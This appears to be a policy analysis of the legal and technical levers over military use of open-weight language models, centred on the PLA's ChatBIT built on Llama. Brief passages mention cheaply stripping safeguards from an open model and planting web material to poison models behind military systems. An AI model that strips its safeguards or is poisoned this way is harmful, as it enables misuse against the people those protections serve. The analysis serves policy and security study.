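| Rule | Where it applies | Whom it binds | Effect on ChatBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
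| Licence terms | After download | People who accept the terms | Gave Meta grounds to object, but no practical way to stop the work |
| Export controls on weights | When weights leave the country | Developers in the exporting country | None in practice |
| Withholding a model | Before release | The developer | Would have sent the team to another base model |
| Chip limits | Before training | Chip makers and sellers | Little, because fine-tuning needs few chips |
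| Purchasing bans | When an agency or contractor buys | American buyers | None |

### Licence terms

A licence is an agreement between the developer and the person who accepts it, so only Meta could have sued over ChatBIT. The US government and the outside programmers who had improved the model were not parties to the Llama licence.

Meta's case would have depended on how the researchers got the weights. If they applied for the first Llama and Meta approved them, they accepted its research terms, and Meta could have sued for breach of contract. If they used a leaked copy, they may never have agreed to any terms, and Meta would have had to rely on copyright. Copyright may not protect weights, because a training program sets them and copyright normally requires a human author. American copyright law also generally doesn't cover copying done abroad.

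Winning a lawsuit would not have helped Meta much. A California court could order the team to delete its copies of the model but could not check in Beijing that it had done so. Chinese courts have enforced open-source software licences between Chinese companies, but a suit against the Academy of Military Sciences over a defense project would be a very different case. In an American court, the academy could claim the immunity that US law gives foreign states. Meta would also have struggled to show a financial loss, since it gave the model away.

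Cheung calls Llama's restrictions "paper tigers" and blames a trust-based approach to releasing technology. The terms could do little to restrain the PLA, so the description is fair in that case. It is too broad for licences in general, because a cloud company that knowingly ran Llama for a Chinese arms maker would risk its relationship with Meta. Cheung proposes "balanced oversight", but an overseer, like Meta, would struggle to control how a laboratory uses a model once the file is on the laboratory's own computer.

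### Export controls on weights

Export law avoids part of this problem because it binds the exporter. An American developer that breaks it faces fines or prosecution in the United States, regardless of what a Chinese court decides.

The US export regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, don't cover "published" technology or software, which roughly means anything available to the public with no restriction on sharing it further. The law firm WilmerHale's guide *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that whether an open-weight model counts as published depends on its licence.

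A plain Apache 2.0 licence fits the definition easily because it lets everyone use and share the model. A licence that forbids military use and makes each recipient pass on the ban fits less well, so a developer that tries to prevent military use could have a weaker claim to the exemption than one that allows it. The first Llama probably did not count as published in February 2023, because Meta gave it only to applicants it had approved.

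#### The January 2025 rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the first American export rule written for model weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for companies based in 18 partner countries such as Britain, Japan and Germany. It required no licence to export open weights.

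According to WilmerHale, the rule counted a model as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁶ computer operations, including any later fine-tuning. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. For ChatBIT's base model, with 13 billion weights and a trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion = 7.8 × 10²²

operations, about 1,300 times below the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵, or roughly a third of it. Even if Meta had kept both models closed, it could have exported them under this rule.

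The Bureau exempted open weights on the grounds that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. It also did not restrict access through apps and programming interfaces. A PLA unit that sent Java code to GPT-3.5 and stored the answers would not have broken this rule, because the weights never left OpenAI's servers.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Trump administration began to withdraw it and told officials not to enforce it. American developers therefore never had to apply for a licence under the rule's section on weights.

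#### The law at the end of 2026

A year later, the government imposed a narrower but much blunter measure. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. That family of models was back on the market by November, when Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 as generally available.

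The order took effect immediately because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. The same letter to Meta about Llama in April 2023 would have done very little, since the weights had been on BitTorrent for a month. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

American developers could still publish powerful weights in late 2026. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

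A ban would also face a constitutional challenge. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that American courts treat computer code as protected speech, so a rule requiring permission to publish it would have to pass the strictest legal test. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, since programmers can learn ideas by reading source code but nobody can read 13 billion numbers that way. Vagle would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. This seems prudent because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after years of litigation.

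### The 2024 study of open weights

The exemption in the January 2025 rule was based partly on a study by another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). President Biden had requested the study in the 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA (2024) published it on 30 July, a month after the ChatBIT paper appeared in China and three months before Reuters reported on the paper.

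NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighs restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring and advised against restrictions for the time being. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), it reasoned that nobody could extrapolate well from current models to future ones. NTIA thought the "marginal risks and benefits" would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of performance, so the government should first gather evidence.

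NTIA's reasoning rested on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to those that already exist. It resembles Meta's argument that Llama added little in China, which holds up well for ChatBIT. But NTIA based its advice on the evidence of 2024 and admitted that it had relatively little insight into future models. The government has more evidence now, including its own finding that Zhipu's newest open model is the most capable in cyber tasks so far. Because NTIA advised monitoring so that the government could act if the risks grew, it would be a mistake to quote that advice in 2026 as a permanent case against restrictions.

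The Commerce Department has continued to monitor Chinese models by testing them. CNAS wants the department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. That would help defenders prepare, though the PLA can download a model the day it is released.

### Withholding a model before release

A developer that never publishes its weights does not have to recover them. Withholding them binds only that developer, and it works only until someone steals the weights or a competitor builds an equally capable model.

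Meta gave the first Llama only to applicants it had screened, but the model leaked within days. If Meta had instead kept it on its own servers, the ChatBIT team would have needed another base model, and by August 2023 it could have used a Chinese one of similar size. The team's paper appeared ten months later, so withholding Llama might not have delayed it at all.

Withholding matters more for the strongest models because they have no equal substitute on the day of release, but substitutes arrive quickly. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Consistent with that range, Zhipu released an open model comparable to Mythos Preview five months after Anthropic decided to withhold it. A few months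 can be valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws the withheld model has found, but a general tool for reading intelligence reports doesn't give them a list of flaws to fix.

American lawmakers have considered rules that would make developers more cautious about releasing models. In 2024, CSIS noted that proposals to limit open models were gaining ground, citing California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse, which is hard to do for a model that others can retrain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill applied to models far larger than Llama-13B and did not address foreign militaries, so it would not have affected ChatBIT.

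### Limits on chips

The chip limits are the American rules that most directly concern the PLA. When the Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, it expected foreign militaries to use AI for faster decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Two years later, engineers at AVIC published a study of a very similar kind of jamming.

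The rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 manages 312 trillion at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

US export rules put a chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more in the most restricted class. The older V100 performs 125 trillion operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,000. The rules cover a chip with that score only if it has at least 3.2 points per square millimetre. The V100 has about 2.5, so it falls outside the limits on advanced chips. Separate rules restrict sales of less advanced hardware to Chinese military buyers, but those are easier to get around by buying through a civilian laboratory or a reseller.

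The chip limits were in force while Zhang's team built ChatBIT, and they evidently did not prevent it. Meta had already done most of the computing in the United States, on chips it could buy freely. Training the base Llama model took about 700 times as many chip-hours as LMSYS later needed to turn it into Vicuna. Touvron and colleagues ran Llama-13B on one V100. Publishing weights therefore weakens chip limits, because anyone who downloads them can use the model without having the chips needed to train it.

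Chip limits have more effect on the Chinese developers whose models the PLA now wants to buy, because training a new model takes thousands of chips for months, and those are harder to smuggle than the handful needed for fine-tuning. But the Bureau of Industry and Security cites reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That may be right, but the limits could still be worth keeping if they delay or weaken each Chinese model. They can't separate civilian from military use, though, because a chip shortage slows a model for hospitals as much as one for a military headquarters.

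### Purchasing bans and the American alternative

Most of the new American measures in late 2026 instead concern Chinese models in American systems. In *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed an October order from the Department of Homeland Security banning DeepSeek's technology from the computers of all federal civilian agencies. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants to go further with the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems. Congress had not passed it when the order came out.

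In their November report, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino made 12 recommendations. Smalley lists several:

- Start an American open-weight AI initiative.
- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Set a standard for tracing where models come from, and create an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.
- Evaluate Chinese models systematically.

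The contents page of the House Homeland Security Committee report also lists a heading on imposing costs for illicit extraction, meaning distillation without permission. The foreword compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to remove. The foreword acknowledges that a model is harder to trace than a radio, because someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

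DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek trained on its own model's answers, shows how difficult it could be to trace a model's origin. A ban on DeepSeek's technology would presumably cover this version. But if an American company trained Llama on DeepSeek's answers in the same way and released the result under its own name, an official would have to decide whether the new model was Chinese.

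Purchasing bans are easier to enforce than licence terms because the government controls its own payments and can audit its contractors. An American ban would not have prevented ChatBIT, since American purchasing rules do not apply to the Academy of Military Sciences. PLA notices that require domestic technology are a partial Chinese equivalent. If both countries fully enforced such rules, each military would use its own country's models, but the rules would not reduce the amount of military AI in either country.

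#### The case for an American open model

The chairmen don't think bans will be enough while Chinese models are cheap and good. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story, reports that they asked the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use the resulting products. The administration was considering a milder step, requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes legislation that would similarly combine promoting American open models with publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

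Open-weight models are in demand in the United States. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60% of the tokens in its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably more price-conscious than most, so the share in the whole economy may be lower. But its figures leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

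An American open model would also be available to the PLA, which would benefit wherever the model outperformed the best Chinese ones. The more the initiative succeeds commercially, the more it could help the PLA, and a licence banning military use would do little to prevent that.

#### Reports that Beijing may limit access

The chairmen also warn that China could stop sharing its models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee report, Beijing has "reportedly considered" restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. This is a second-hand account of a discussion, not a decision. The foreword also mentions new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but those are ordinary business terms and weak evidence of a state policy. Chinese developers were still publishing strong models in the autumn. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek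 V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable models available in September.

If Beijing imposed such a limit, foreigners would keep the models they had already downloaded but would not get later ones. The PLA would presumably keep full access. The limit would resemble the limits Anthropic and OpenAI place on their best models, except that a government would impose it.

### Three positions on release

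People who want to restrict release point out that publication is permanent. They can now also cite the House report's estimate that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model. If a model can write working exploits, it is useful to a military as downloaded, without training it on 100,000 dialogues or a special dataset.

Opponents of an American restriction argue that it would deny the PLA very little while Chinese companies publish comparable models. This argument is hard to answer for models like Llama-13B, but weaker for models that are better than every open Chinese one. A rule limited to those stronger models would burden ordinary developers little. However, it would become outdated every few months, whenever a new Chinese release caught up, so officials would have to measure the gap quickly enough to keep the rule current.

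The second group wants American companies to keep publishing so that the world builds on American technology. Clegg argued this for Meta in 2024, and Hedlin, Uren and the House chairmen now make similar arguments. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is more relaxed, including about Chinese models. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quotes him as saying that excellent open-source models "should be used". His view also suits Nvidia's business, because the company sells chips to people who run models from any country.

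Chinese models have spread fast enough to make this group's worry credible. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts their share of global AI workloads at 1% in late 2024 and 30% a year later. But setting the standard gives a country less power than the group suggests. The publisher of an open model can only decline to publish the next one, whereas a supplier of telephone networks can cut off spare parts. The best argument for publishing American open models, and a good one, is that they would give American companies and agencies an alternative to software they have reason to distrust, but this is unrelated to limiting the PLA.

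*Mind the Gap* (Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, 2024) argues that policy on AI and security had focused on whether models might help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and had neglected the uses armies were already pursuing in intelligence, surveillance and target selection. Limits on computing power or on releasing weights don't address those uses well, because much smaller models can contribute to them. ChatBIT, which was at less than a thousandth of the 2025 threshold, supports that point.

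Khlaaf and colleagues give two main reasons for separating military systems from commercial models. First, developers train commercial models on huge collections of public text that include personal information, which could help an adversary identify and target people. Second, anyone can plant material on the web for developers to collect, or study a public model for weaknesses, and then exploit the planted material or the weaknesses to attack a military system built on that model. The researchers conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI, and personal data, from commercial models altogether.

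On this view, Defense Llama is as much of a mistake as ChatBIT. A defense ministry would answer that it can't match commercial developers' spending and that a purpose-built model would be worse. Published tests give this some support, since an ordinary Llama 3 did about as well as the Army's own TRACLM on Army course questions. The ministry would also say that its rivals will use commercial models anyway.

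Khlaaf and colleagues are partly describing a danger to the army that uses the model, so if a commercial model makes a targeting system easy to deceive, a rival's use of one is no reason to adopt one. Their proposal is also the easiest to enforce at home, because a government can tell its own forces what to buy, but it does nothing to restrain a foreign army. It would also rule out commercial models for work where an error does little harm, such as searching maintenance manuals. A ministry could reasonably accept a commercial model for that work and keep it out of targeting.

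### A rule between rival states

If the United States and China agreed to allow civilian AI and forbid military AI, they would first have to define military use. The PLA wanted DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records, Lockheed Martin's engineers use Llama to write code, and Oracle's tool finds faults in military aircraft. Banning all three uses would make the treaty very broad, but allowing them would let both militaries keep the servers, models and trained staff they would need for targeting.

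Even if the two governments agreed on the definition, an inspector could not tell from a model file's hash how the model is being used. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. If a civilian hospital and a military headquarters run the same downloaded file, the hashes will match. The match proves only that nobody has fine-tuned either copy and saved the result in that file.

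The evidence of military use would be in other places, and the headquarters could hide most of it:

- **Adapters.** Staff could keep a LoRA adapter on a memory stick and load it after the inspector leaves.
- **Documents.** A retrieval system becomes a military one when someone gives it military documents to search. An inspector would have to read those documents to be sure, and no army would show a rival its intelligence files.
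- **Questions and answers.** Logs would be the best evidence, but the inspected side keeps them and can delete or rewrite them.
- **Hardware.** A gaming card that can run the model looks the same in an office as in a command post.

Testing a model's knowledge would not distinguish military copies from civilian ones either. DeepSeek V3 did very well on American military rules in the Virginia Tech test without special training, so a hospital's copy would do just as well.

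A little arithmetic shows how little a clean inspection would be worth. Say the inspector's government thinks there is a 30% chance that the headquarters is cheating. Both a cheat and an honest office would have the file, so finding it leaves the estimate at 30%. Suppose also that a cheat is careless enough to leave incriminating logs one time in ten, and an honest office never has any. If the inspector finds no such logs, the chance of cheating becomes

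(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.28

The visit has lowered suspicion from 30% to 28%. A government worried enough to prepare its own secret program before the inspection would still be worried enough afterwards.

Other treaties on technology with both civilian and military uses have relied on physical measurements. Power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons usually need around 90%, and an inspector can test a sample. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon partly by its purpose, and its inspectors can compare the quantity of a chemical in a factory with what the declared business would need. Model weights have no physical property like enrichment to test, and counting copies would not show how widely a model is used, because a single copy can serve one office or a thousand.

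The two states could count large data centres instead, since these draw a lot of power and are hard to hide from satellites. They could also require chips that record their computations, if each state trusted the other not to tamper with them. Both methods would be better at detecting the training of a large new model than the use of an old one. A limit on training would also restrict civilian AI, which the agreement was supposed to leave alone, and it would not affect models both armies have already downloaded.

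Inspectors might do better with informants, intercepted messages and captured equipment. But a treaty would give both governments a strong reason to stop publishing the papers, patents and procurement notices that outsiders now rely on.
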